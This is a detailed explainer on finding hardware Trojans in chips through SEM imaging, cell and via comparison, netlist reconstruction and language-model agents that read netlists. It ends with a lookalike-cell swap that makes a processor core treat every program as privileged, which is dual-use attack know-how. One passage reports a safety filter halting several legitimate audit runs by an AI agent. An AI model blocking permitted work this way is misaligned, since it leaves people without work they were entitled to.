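The simplest comparison subtracts the brightness of each pixel in one image from the brightness of the same pixel in the other. Matching areas come out black, and an added gate appears as a bright patch. In *SEMBA* (2015), Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues used an early version of this approach. They photographed the chip from the front, evened out the contrast and subtracted the images, according to Vashistha and colleagues.

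Courbon and colleagues report a 100% success rate and say that the method detects any Trojan the size of a transistor. That figure means little to a buyer because, as Vashistha and colleagues note, the work covered only added gates and transistors, not exchanged ones. According to a 2022 article in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, it also involved a single image and did not address variation in manufacturing or imaging.

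Such variation is a serious problem for subtraction. If one picture is 20 gray levels brighter than the other, the difference is 20 even where the circuits are identical. If the pictures are misaligned by one pixel, every feature gets a bright outline.

Trojan Scanner, which Vashistha and colleagues tested on their smart card chip, compares images by structural similarity, which depends more on pattern than on brightness. The software first aligns the two images and filters out fine-grained noise. It then converts each to black and white, adjusting the cutoff from place to place because brightness varies across the die. Last, it smooths the edges and fills small holes left by noise.

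The software then compares a small window around each pixel, x, with the same window in the other picture, y. The standard formula is:

SSIM = [(2μxμy + C1) × (2σxy + C2)] ÷ [(μx² + μy² + C1) × (σx² + σy² + C2)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is the variance of that brightness. The covariance, σxy, measures how closely the bright and dark areas of the two windows coincide. C1 and C2 are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Identical windows score 1. The paper prints a plus sign between the two factors in the numerator, but the standard definition multiplies them.

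Suppose two windows have the same pattern, but one has an average brightness of 100 and the other 120, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the standard deviation is 40 in both, the covariance is 1,600 and the score is 0.98, so the difference in brightness barely lowers the score. If the patterns are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the score falls to about 0.02.

Vashistha and colleagues did not have the chip's layout, so they used a high-quality picture of the chip as the reference. They took more pictures at dwell times of 3.2, 10 and 32 µs per pixel and edited Trojans into them by changing, adding and deleting features. The software marked suspicious areas on a map. Noise in the faster scans caused false alarms, mostly spots of a few pixels. The researchers removed many of these by erosion, which trims the edge of every marked area until the smallest ones disappear. Erosion can also remove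 real changes of that size, and the final maps show both missed changes and some false alarms.

The experiment shows that the idea can work, but the researchers give no detection rate. The test was also easier than a real inspection because the reference and suspect images showed the same chip, with no manufacturing variation between them.

A later version of Trojan Scanner uses the layout as its reference. Electronic Device Failure Analysis warns that this can cause false alarms because the drawn shapes lack the variation of a real chip. The article proposes training a neural network on real and artificial pictures of cells to recognize cell types. The network identifies each cell in the picture, and software compares the results with the design file. This method should tolerate rough edges and uneven brightness better than a pixel comparison, as long as the training pictures resemble the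 chip being examined.

### Comparing cell by cell

A reduced layout can be enough for a cell comparison, which needs only a list of cell types and positions. *A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (2015) proposes using pattern recognition to count how often each standard cell occurs on the chip. The totals can reveal an added or replaced cell, but not two cells that have swapped positions, because the totals stay the same.

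Puschner and colleagues avoid this problem by checking every cell at its own position. Their program cuts each cell out of the image and puts it in a standard orientation, since a design may contain the same cell upright, rotated by 180 degrees, mirrored, or both. The next step depends on the cell's label.

**Filler cells.** If the file lists a filler cell, the program looks for vias, which appear from the back as bright round spots. It reduces the noise, keeps only pixels above a certain brightness and searches for spots of the right size. It then checks whether each spot has enough contrast and whether its brightness falls off toward the edge as a via's should. If a spot passes both checks, the program flags the cell.

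**Logic cells.** If the file lists a logic cell, the program compares it with a template, which is a picture of another cell with the same label. Dorschel and colleagues report that the original program simply used the first example of each type that it found. Template matching slides one picture over the other and keeps the best score. A common score is the correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(T − T̄)(I − Ī) ÷ √[Σ(T − T̄)² × Σ(I − Ī)²]

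T and I are the brightnesses of corresponding pixels in the template and the cell, T̄ and Ī are their averages, and the sums run over all the pixels. A perfect match scores 1. If the best score is below a chosen threshold, the program flags the cell as possibly replaced.

Template matching has trouble distinguishing cells that differ in only a few details, because most of their pixels still match. The team therefore added a second comparison, which uses a mask showing only the vias found by the via detector. Suppose a cell has ten vias of equal size that together cover a tenth of its area. If one is missing, only 1% of the pixels in the full picture change, but the mask loses a tenth of its bright pixels. This makes the mask more sensitive to small differences, but it also depends on the software finding the vias correctly.

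### The four-chip experiment

The experiment by Puschner and colleagues is valuable because it tested the whole process on real chips and counted both misses and false alarms. According to CASA, team member Thorben Moos had designed the four chips during doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the layouts and the chips.

Moos acted as the red team, imitating an attacker by changing the layout files at random positions. To imitate an added cell, Moos replaced a logic cell in the file with filler, so the chip had logic where the file showed filler. To imitate a replaced cell, Moos substituted a different cell of the same size in the file. The blue team prepared and photographed the chips from the back, then searched for differences between the images and the files without knowing what had changed or where.

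The team's presentation is inconsistent about how many cells were added and how many were replaced. An early slide lists six additions and four replacements per chip, but the results table lists four additions and six replacements. The dataset's description, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, confirms the table's figures, and Dorschel and colleagues also count six replacements per chip. The whole experiment therefore had 16 additions and 24 replacements.

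The table gives the results. The totals and the number of cells per false alarm are calculated from the team's figures, and the times are approximate.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 | 3,410,580 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 | 5.951 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |
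| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 21 of 24 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 | 496 |
| Cells per false alarm | 3,337 | 95,177 | 61,188 | 4,077 | 6,597 |
| Imaging (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 | 146 |
| Computation (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. It found every change on the three older chips and every added cell on all four, but only half of the replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The overall rate is therefore too high an estimate for replaced cells in a 28 nm chip.

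The detection rate for those cells is also very uncertain because the test included only six of them. The team found three, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%. Even on the older chips, where the team found all 18 replaced cells, the true rate could be as low as about 85%.

A Trojan that requires several replaced cells gives the analyst several chances to find it. If each replaced cell had an independent 50% chance of detection, a three-cell Trojan would escape detection one time in eight. But an attacker might make the same replacement three times, and software that misses one is likely to miss the others too.

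Computation took much less time than imaging. In their conference talk *Unlocking Hardware Security*, Walendy, e7p and Becker explain that imaging requires a laboratory but ordinary computers can handle the analysis. The times in the table do not include preparing the chips or checking the flags by hand.

### Why the 28 nm chip was harder

The 28 nm chip produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. It had 43% of the cells, so it would have produced more than any of the others even at an equal rate. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from image quality. Dorschel and colleagues found that the 28 nm images had much more noise and less contrast between the vias and their surroundings. A noisy spot in a filler cell can look like a via, while noise in a logic cell makes it match the template less closely.

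Dust also obscures more cells on a chip with smaller cells. According to CASA, one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 false alarms across the four chips, a little under a third of the total.

The blue team also spent less microscope time on each cell at 28 nm. Dividing the imaging time by the number of cells gives about 0.09 seconds per cell, compared with 0.21 seconds at 40 nm and 0.27 seconds at 90 nm. These figures are rough because imaging time may include moving the stage, but they suggest that a slower scan might have helped. In an interview with COMPAMED, team member Steffen Becker mentions buying a better microscope. But better images may not be enough, because Dorschel and colleagues found that some 28 nm cell types have identical via patterns.

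A laboratory cannot predict its false alarm rate from the technology node alone. The 90 nm chip produced slightly more false alarms per cell than the 28 nm chip, even though its cells were about seven times as large. All 136 of its false alarms came from the template comparison. A different scoring method later produced only 30 on the same images, so the original method probably caused most of the 136.

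### Checking a flag by hand

An analyst first compares the flagged cell with its template and several other cells with the same label. If the cell matches the others but not the template, the template may be damaged or unusual. If the software flags many cells in one area, the analyst should rule out misalignment or a stitching error before considering each cell separately.

Dust may explain a flag, but the cell underneath could still be incorrect. The laboratory should clean the spot and photograph it again, or examine the same position on another die. Until then, it should report the cell as not inspected. The same applies to a cell too blurred for the analyst to identify its type.

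If the image is clean and the cell looks like another type, the chip really does differ from the file. The difference could still be harmless, because the laboratory may have the wrong revision of the layout or the foundry may have changed the design to increase the share of working chips. Vashistha and colleagues note that foundries may move or resize logic cells for this purpose, and assume that foundries would tell the design house. The analyst should ask for a record of such changes, because an undocumented one would look the same as tampering.

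Examining a second die helps the analyst tell preparation damage from a real difference between the chip and the layout. If the second die has the same unexpected cell in the same place, preparation damage is very unlikely, and the cause must lie in manufacturing or in the layout file. If it has the expected cell, the analyst should return to the first die's original images, since somebody may have altered only some of the chips.

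Checking the flags by hand was manageable in this experiment. At one minute each, the 517 false alarms would take less than nine hours. On the 28 nm chip, only seven of the 367 flags were real, about one in 52. An inspector who has dismissed 50 harmless flags in a row may become careless, so a laboratory should have a second person review at least some of the dismissals.

### Setting the threshold

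The threshold determines how different a cell must look before the software flags it. With a stricter threshold, the software flags more altered cells, but also more unaltered ones that the inspector has to check. The three missed cells at 28 nm looked enough like the type named in the file to pass. A stricter threshold might have caught them, but each additional 0.1% of cells flagged on that chip would have added about 1,470 to check.

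A missed Trojan usually costs the buyer far more than an hour of an inspector's time, so the laboratory should accept many false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues suggest ranking the cells by how well they fit their claimed type compared with the alternatives, and inspecting the worst ones first until the budget runs out. The buyer can then see what more checking would cost. The ranking does not show how many altered cells are further down the list.

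Dorschel and colleagues note that the original method relied on thresholds specific to each set of images. A laboratory that examines a new chip will therefore have to set its own. To do this without altering any silicon, it can change the labels of several thousand cells in a copy of the layout, run the comparison and count how many changes the software detects at each threshold. The red team used the same method, but a larger number of changes gives a much more precise detection rate. The laboratory should report the rate for each kind of exchange separately, because a good average could hide a pair of cell types that the software always confuses.

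The laboratory should choose the threshold before it runs the real comparison. Otherwise, it could loosen the threshold just because the number of flags was inconvenient. It should also state the threshold and the measured detection rate in the report.

### The public dataset

The researchers published the images, the reduced layouts and their software, ChipSuite. The dataset includes the original tiles, which overlap by 10%, and their positions after stitching. It omits the locations of the 40 changes, but the paper includes pictures of them that other researchers can use to check their results. The team offers the locations or the unaltered layouts to researchers who need them.

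A buyer can ask a laboratory to run its software on this dataset and report how many changes it finds, how many false alarms it raises and how long the checking takes. The results would let the buyer compare laboratories on the same images. The test is not fully blind, because the pictures of the changes are public, and it does not measure a laboratory's skill in preparing or photographing a chip.

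### What the experiment did not test

The blue team photographed only the cell layer, so the experiment provides no detection rate for changes confined to the upper wiring. Comparing the metal layers would also require software that traces wires of varying shape instead of matching cells against templates.

The experiment also did not test changes to memory blocks, analog circuits or the circuits that connect the chip to its package, because the reduced layouts left them out. Within the standard cell areas, the red team placed its changes at random. A skilled attacker would look for cells that resemble each other, so the detection rate for a deliberate attack could be lower.

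The team also did not test a chip as large as those used in data centers. The largest area it examined was 2.1 square millimeters, while the Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 square millimeters and large AI accelerators are several times bigger. At the 28 nm chip's rate, 100 square millimeters of logic would produce about 37,000 false alarms, which would take more than 600 hours to check at one minute each. The smallest process the team tested was 28 nm, so it did not measure a detection rate for the smaller cells in current accelerators.

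## Reconstructing the circuit when no layout is available

An analyst without a layout file can still recover the netlist from the images and work out what the circuit does. The laboratory has to photograph every layer, and software has to trace the wiring as well as recognize the cells.

### From images to a netlist

In a step called segmentation, software decides which pixels of each image belong to wires, vias, transistor gates or background. Many programs reduce noise and even out the brightness between tiles beforehand, although Karadağ and colleagues report that this does not always improve the result. Afterward, some programs look for violations of the manufacturing rules, such as a wire too narrow or too close to its neighbor, because these probably come from a mistake in the image analysis.

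The software then identifies the logic gates. If the analyst has pictures of the foundry's standard cells, template matching can find each cell type in the transistor layer. Otherwise, the analyst has to build a library from the chip's own images, by hand or with software that finds repeating patterns, and use the transistors in each cell type to work out its function. Most cell types appear many times in a design, which saves work, but a mistake about one type affects every copy.

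Finally, the software follows the wires and vias from each cell's output to the inputs it drives, which completes the netlist.

### How one missed via changes the recovered logic

Suppose the block that checks firmware contains an AND gate with two inputs. Input s is 1 if the signature is valid, and input v is 1 if the version is permitted. The chip accepts the firmware only if both are 1. The wire for s reaches the gate through a single via, and a speck of dust hides that via in the image.

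In the recovered netlist, nothing drives the gate's first input. A program that simulates the netlist has to assume some value for it, and the choice changes the result:

| Signature valid (s) | Version permitted (v) | Real output | Output if the missing input is 1 | Output if the missing input is 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

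If the program sets the unknown value to 1, the circuit seems to accept firmware with an invalid signature, and an analyst could mistake a speck of dust for a backdoor. If the program sets it to 0, the circuit seems to reject all firmware.

A simple check can catch this error, because every gate input needs something to drive it. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that correcting some errors through such checks on the netlist may take less effort than re-examining the images. But if the software also joins the loose input to a neighboring wire, t, the input has a driver, the recovered function becomes t AND v, and the netlist passes the check. The analyst can then find the error only by noticing that the function makes no sense, or by examining the images or another die.

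### Why pixel accuracy misleads

Researchers often score segmentation by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels marked as wire in both the result and the correct answer ÷ pixels marked as wire in either

A perfect match scores 1. If the software leaves a two-pixel gap in a wire 10 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels long, it misses 20 of 10,000 pixels and scores 0.998, but the connection is broken. If it draws the wire one pixel too narrow on each side, it scores 0.8, although the connection is correct.

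Electrically significant differences (ESD) are a better measure because they count only mistakes that change the circuit. Gehrmann and colleagues, who credit the measure to a 2018 paper by Trindade and others, count four kinds:

- opens, where the software breaks a wire that is continuous on the chip
- shorts, where it joins separate wires
- false positives, where it draws a wire that does not exist
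- false negatives, where it misses a wire completely

The error rate is the number of these differences divided by the number of metal lines. Gehrmann and colleagues used it to compare their software, SAMSEM, with several other methods. These included SAMIC, an earlier program of the same type, and U-Net and FCN, which are established neural networks for segmentation. They trained on images from seven chips, then tested on other images from the same chips and on images from seven chips not used in training.

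| Method | IoU, familiar chips | ESD rate, familiar chips | IoU, new chips | ESD rate, new chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAMSEM | 0.925 | 0.72% | 0.888 | 5.53% |
| SAMSEM, small patches only | 0.900 | 0.78% | 0.852 | 9.52% |
| SAMIC | 0.899 | 5.98% | 0.831 | 27.16% |
| U-Net | 0.905 | 4.44% | 0.753 | 44.90% |
| FCN | 0.907 | 5.68% | 0.751 | 38.38% |

On the familiar chips, the version of SAMSEM that used only small patches had a slightly lower IoU than FCN but made about one seventh as many electrical errors, so a buyer who chose between them by IoU would pick the wrong one.

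The ESD rate is also limited because it counts every error equally, whether the wire carries a security signal or does nothing important. In this study it covered only wires, because the researchers left vias to other software. It also depends on a correct answer for comparison. The worst image from the familiar chips had 92 errors, which the researchers trace to a slight misalignment between the image and the hand-checked answer.

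### From thresholds to trained models

The oldest automatic method for metal layers is thresholding, which treats every pixel brighter than a certain value as metal. It needs no training data, and an analyst can see why it fails. But residue and uneven brightness can push background above the threshold or wires below it, so an analyst has to adjust the settings for each chip and often for each layer. *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation* (2020) states that methods developed for optical microscope images do not work reliably on SEM images. Template matching on the cell layer has a similar weakness because it needs images of the right cells taken under similar conditions.

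Supervised learning replaces hand-set rules with a model trained on images that people have labeled. The model can learn to ignore noise and uneven brightness, but labeling takes a long time, and the model may fail on a chip unlike those it was trained on. In the table, U-Net's error rate rises tenfold on new chips.

Transfer learning starts from a model that has already learned to recognize shapes in other images. SAMSEM adapts Segment Anything Model 2, which Meta trained on ordinary photographs. Without adaptation, the model had an error rate of 75.6% on chip images. Gehrmann and colleagues retrained it with images from 48 metal layers of 14 chips, with structures ranging from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. For the test on new chips, they left seven of the 14 out of the training.

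SAMSEM's model works on images 1,024 pixels wide, and shrinking a 10,000-pixel-wide image to that size merges neighboring wires. Splitting the image into small patches avoids this, but the model tends to detect nonexistent wires in patches that contain only metal or only background. SAMSEM therefore segments each image both ways and uses the better result for each patch. If both results are full of specks, it flags the patch for a person to check.

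Penalizing the model during training for breaking or joining wires lowered the error rate on familiar chips from 0.88% to 0.72%, but the rate on new chips rose slightly, from 5.21% to 5.53%. Adding more chips to the training set helped more consistently. The error rate on new chips kept falling as the training set grew from one chip to seven, with no sign of leveling off.

### Synthetic images and shared training

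Few laboratories have images from many chips, and those that do can rarely share them. Researchers have tried to get around this by generating artificial training images.

*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (Lee, Wilson and colleagues, August 2026) starts with 505 small images from one smart card chip. One neural network learns to draw new layouts in the same style, and another turns each drawing into a realistic SEM image. Together they produce 5,000 images whose correct segmentation is known from the start. A U-Net trained only on these images scored an IoU of 0.918 on real images, compared with 0.904 for one trained on 350 real images.

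The gain is small, and the comparison may favor the synthetic data. The researchers cut the 505 images from a single picture whose area is less than a seventh of the images' combined area, so the images apparently overlap, and the test images may share features with those used to train the generators. The labels for the real images came from another segmentation program, whose accuracy was 0.99 on metal but only 0.86 on polysilicon, so the score partly measures agreement with that program. The team did not count opens and shorts or test a second chip. The experiment therefore shows that synthetic images can replace real ones from the same chip, but not that they help with an unfamiliar one.

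Laboratories could also use federated learning to train a model together without exchanging images. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the model changes to a central server, which averages them. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (April 2026), Lee, Bowman and colleagues simulated nine participants with ten synthetic 32 nm images each. The shared model reached an IoU of 0.955, compared with 0.935 for a model trained on one participant's ten images and 0.957 for one trained on all 90 images pooled.

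Sharing the training thus achieved nearly the full benefit of sharing the data, but under easy conditions, because all the images came from the same generator with the same settings. Real laboratories would have different chips and microscopes.

The arrangement also protects the images less than it seems to. The researchers acted as a dishonest server that starts with a random image and adjusts it until it would change the model in the same way as a participant's real image. The reconstructions scored poorly on numerical measures, with an average structural similarity of 0.29, but even the worst were recognizable. The test favored the attacker because each participant trained on just one image before sending its update. Still, a chip company that agrees to federated learning to keep its layout secret would need further protection.

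### Why people still have to correct the results

Karadağ and colleagues give two reasons why models transfer poorly between chips. Shapes and materials differ between technology nodes and between layers. Preparation and imaging also change the resolution, brightness, contrast and noise, so two laboratories' images of the same chip may differ in ways that affect a model. A large and varied set of images would help, but a single research group can hardly collect one, and legal restrictions usually prevent publication. Gehrmann and colleagues, for example, released their trained model but could not release the images of 13 of their 14 chips. The survey recommends photographing openly published designs made with open process design kits, because researchers could share those images legally.

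Even with better models, people will need to correct the results by hand, because some of the information is missing from the images. In the SAMSEM tests, sample preparation had torn out some vias and removed some wires, leaving only their outlines. Elsewhere, dark halos around the vias hid the metal beneath. The people who labeled the images sometimes could not tell whether two wires touched.

The amount of correction needed depends on whether the software was trained on images of the chip. At SAMSEM's error rates, a layer with a million metal lines would have about 7,200 errors if it was and 55,300 if it wasn't. Correcting 55,300 errors at one minute each would take more than 900 hours, even if the analyst already knew where they were. Labeling a few images from the new chip and retraining the model may therefore save time overall. The survey also favors software that reports a confidence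 level, so that analysts can concentrate on the least certain results.

### From gates to functions

A netlist with a million unnamed gates is accurate but unreadable. Analysts make sense of it by grouping related gates. The bits of one register usually share control signals and have similar logic around them. Adders contain chains of gates that pass a carry from one bit to the next. A controller, which steps the circuit through its states, has registers whose outputs feed back into their own inputs.

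Software can compare each group of gates with a library of known functions. If it finds a possible match, such as a 32-bit adder, it can try to prove that the group behaves like one. The analyst then has to work out from these blocks what the whole circuit does and judge whether that is suspicious. Karadağ and colleagues found that research concentrates on grouping and identifying gates, while experts still do the final interpretation manually. They also found that almost all netlist methods assume an error-free netlist, which image analysis does not produce.

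In an equivalence check against a formal specification or another netlist, software searches for an input that makes the outputs differ. If it finds one, the analyst can use that input to start locating the discrepancy. If the search runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTLREX* that an earlier program, WolFEx, reported success if it found no difference before its time limit. A buyer should ask how many of a laboratory's "equivalent" results are completed proofs.

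An equivalence check against a netlist from a second die can also help find extraction errors, since dust and scratches will be in different places on the two dies. It will not reveal an error that the software makes every time, such as misreading one cell type.

### Language models and agents

Three papers from November 2026 measured how well language models can read a netlist. None started from microscope images.

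*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that uses language models to turn netlists back into readable hardware code. LOCA first cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related registers. A separate agent rewrites each piece, and a formal tool either proves the new version equivalent or returns an input for which the two versions differ. Other agents assemble the proven pieces, with a proof at each step. A gate-by-gate copy would also pass these proofs, so the researchers counted a recovery as successful only if it removed more than 60% of the netlist's basic logic operators.

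LOCA succeeded at least once with 17 of the 21 tested combinations of a language model and a circuit, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist in one prompt. Dividing the netlist in other ways did not work, even when the pieces were of similar size, which suggests that giving the models complete functions matters more than giving them small tasks. The median run with the cheapest model cost less than a dollar. The final version recovered circuits of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered one with 20,794 gates in one of two runs.

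Tang and colleagues gave a language model specialized tools for probing and checking circuits. The model recovered readable, proven code for all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, four more than WolFEx. When its code for one circuit kept failing the check, the model tested two inputs whose sum was near 512. The circuit treated a sum of 511 as 511 but a sum of 512 as −512, which showed that it was using a signed number, so the model corrected its code. The contest netlists contained arithmetic and selection logic but no registers, so they were simpler in structure than a processor.

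Finding faults is closer to what a buyer needs. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) planted eight defects in a circuit of 2,072 cells and gave agents the circuit's specification. To pass, an agent had to write tests that accepted the correct circuit, rejected every defective version and exposed each defect separately. An agent based on GPT-6.1-sol passed three of five valid runs with the netlist and two of four with a layout file, for which it wrote its own program to extract the netlist. An agent based on DeepSeek-flash passed two of five with the netlist.

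Of 29 failed runs on this circuit, 26 overlooked at least one defective version and four rejected the correct one. A real search for Trojans would be harder, because the agents were given the number of defects and a complete specification. When the researchers reworded the task, the GPT agent almost stopped reading the netlist and instead compared simulations with the specification. Its pass rate was similar, but this approach could easily miss a Trojan whose trigger never occurs in simulation.

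The sample is also small, with only 101 valid runs out of 148. The model provider's safety filter stopped seven of the GPT agent's 44 runs on these audits, so a laboratory that relies on a commercial model should check that such a filter will not stop its work partway through.

In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered a small AI circuit of about 1,900 gates from its layout file in under ten minutes, and the result matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. Reading a clean netlist of a small block is therefore becoming easy, and much of the remaining difficulty is getting a clean netlist from the images. If the software misses a via or misidentifies a cell, an agent will produce readable code that is provably equivalent to the wrong circuit. When Efe and colleagues hid the functions of the cells in a 43-gate circuit, simulation still left 379 possible interpretations.

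### How much of the published work others can reproduce

Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 papers, of which 87 were on recovering circuits from chips, 77 on analyzing netlists and 23 on field programmable gate arrays. Only four of the papers on chips deal with nodes of 22 nm or below. The reviewers found 30 published artifacts (software, images or other research materials) and tried to repeat the results. Five of the artifacts were no longer accessible. All 20 available tools ran, though 14 needed adjustments first.

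The reviewers reproduced key results for seven artifacts, or 4% of the 187 papers. The share is low mainly because few researchers publish their materials. Only 18 papers had working tools and results that the reviewers could test, and the reviewers succeeded with seven of these. Most of the other attempts failed because test images, netlists or scoring software were missing, so those results are unconfirmed but may still be correct.

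Published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how accurately a laboratory will recover the circuit from a buyer's chip. The buyer can ask the laboratory to first recover part of a chip made at a similar process node, whose netlist is held by an outside party. The buyer can also ask it to report the opens, shorts and misidentified cells before and after manual correction, and the hours the correction took.

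## Alterations that the images may not reveal

A laboratory can prepare, photograph and analyze a chip correctly and still miss an alteration, because some alterations do not show in the type of image the laboratory took. A buyer who knows which alterations matter most can check beforehand whether the planned images would show them.

### Six kinds of alteration and their traces

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) sorts Trojans by whether the foundry adds, replaces or removes circuitry. Sorting alterations by the physical trace they leave is more useful for planning an inspection.

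| Alteration | Trace | Where and how it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cells | Contacts where the layout has filler | Transistor layer, SEM from the back | Dust and noise can look like contacts |
| Replaced cells | Different contacts or gates | Transistor layer, SEM from the back; sometimes the lowest metal layer | Some cell types look alike |
| Rerouted wires | Wires or vias in different places | Wiring layers, SEM after delayering | Each layer needs its own preparation and scan |
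| Changed doping | No change of shape | Contacts or doped silicon, SEM images that show electrical differences | High magnification over a large area |
| Changed dimensions | Narrower or thinner wires or transistors | The affected layer, SEM measurement; a cross-section for thickness | Dimensions also vary normally |
| Changed data or fuses | Different electrical state of memory cells | Memory block, electron or ion images that show electrical differences | The layout does not contain the data |

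Removing a cell or wire leaves the same kinds of trace as replacing or rerouting one.

Even an added cell can go unnoticed if the image is unsuitable. *He-ion Beam Imaging for Accurate Hardware Trojan Detection* reports that filler cells and heavily doped silicon were hard to tell apart in its SEM images, so an attacker could exchange one for the other unnoticed. The researchers also took helium ion beam images for comparison. Puschner and colleagues avoided the problem by looking for contacts instead.

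The laboratory has to measure dimensions to find changes in them, because a wire that is slightly too narrow still connects the right points. It also has to know how much the width normally varies. Some changes affect the whole chip. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes Trojans that alter the manufacturing process so that every transistor wears out early, and notes that a defender would have to measure many chips destructively to find them.

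### Stored data and fuses

Many chips contain a small memory that the manufacturer writes once to store serial numbers, keys and factory settings. One common type uses antifuses, which start as insulators and become permanent connections when a high voltage breaks them down. A single changed bit could matter a great deal if, for example, it controlled whether a test interface stayed open after the chip left the factory.

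Zonenberg (2025) explains in a conference talk that all the bits of an antifuse memory look the same in an ordinary SEM image. The solution was to make voltage differences visible. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes using a focused ion beam to read a 40 nm antifuse memory, a type that manufacturers had promoted as highly secure.

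The layout file shows the memory cells but not what the factory wrote into them, so to check the bits read from a chip, the buyer needs the vendor's record of the correct values for that particular part. If the memory holds secret keys, the vendor may refuse to provide those values and may also object to a laboratory reading them.

### Cells that look alike from the back

In the four-chip experiment, the blue team missed three replaced cells at 28 nm. The images could have been poor, or the cells could have looked too similar to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the images to distinguish between these explanations.

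The researchers reduced each cell type to the positions of its vias. For each type, their program took 50 examples from the chip, aligned them and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. A speck of dust affects only one of the 50 examples, so the combined pattern contains very little noise. The researchers checked every pattern by hand and had to correct fewer than 10%.

The program then laid one pattern over another and counted two vias as matching if they were less than half the process's minimum feature spacing apart. The similarity score is:

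similarity = matching via positions ÷ all via positions found in either cell

In the paper's example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 via positions between them, of which 12 match. The other four do not match because two vias exist only in one of the cells, and one via in each cell has no partner close enough. The score is therefore 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

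The researchers scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, since an attacker could swap one for the other without disturbing the neighboring cells. The table shows the results, with the number and share of exposed cells calculated from the paper's cell counts.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score of all pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
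| Highest score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to these pairs | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |
| Share of all cells, including filler | 1.8% | 0% | 0.003% | 0.7% |

Three of the four libraries therefore contain at least one pair with identical via patterns. Nearly all of these pairs are logical opposites. Four of the five at 28 nm consist of an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth, like the pair at 90 nm, consists of an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if they are the same. The 40 nm pair consists of a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0.

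The number of lookalike pairs in a library is a poor measure of how vulnerable a chip is. The 90 nm library has only one such pair, but the 90 nm chip uses both cell types so often that a larger share of its cells could be exchanged than on the 28 nm chip. Some pairs with a score of 1 also differ slightly in features other than vias, but it is unclear whether an inspector could rely on these differences.

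### Detection with via positions

Dorschel and colleagues also used the patterns to search for altered cells. Their program flags a cell if another type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout file. It found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm.

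At 65 nm, false positives rose from six to more than 5,000 because the program misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The older template comparison was less sensitive to these spots, so the researchers recommend using both methods together.

The red team had chosen its replacements at random, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They took all the cells in the ten most similar pairs of each library and compared each with its partner's pattern, as if someone had exchanged it.

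The program could not reliably tell apart the members of pairs with identical patterns. At 28 nm, it was much more reliable from the sixth pair onward, where the members of a pair may differ by only one via. At 65 nm, it missed about half the exchanges in two of the ten pairs and about a fifth or fewer in the others.

Image quality was therefore only part of the problem at 28 nm. Sharper images of the same kind cannot show the difference between two cells whose vias are in the same places. Examining more parts does not help either, because the exchanged cell looks correct on every die.

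### How far the lookalike result extends

The finding concerns images taken from the back of these four chips. Images of the lowest metal layer might distinguish some pairs of similar gates, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm. They would probably not distinguish the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm, whose contacts are in the same places and whose metal differs little or not at all.

Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike in newer processes, because tighter spacing makes their layout more regular. Their evidence is thin because they examined one 28 nm library and nothing newer. They also cite a study of a 55 nm library that found no identical via patterns. A laboratory should therefore measure how alike the cells are in the library it is examining.

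The team altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what lookalike cells make possible. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read protected memory or bypass the firmware checks. The swaps required no new wiring, so tracing the connections between cells would not reveal them either.

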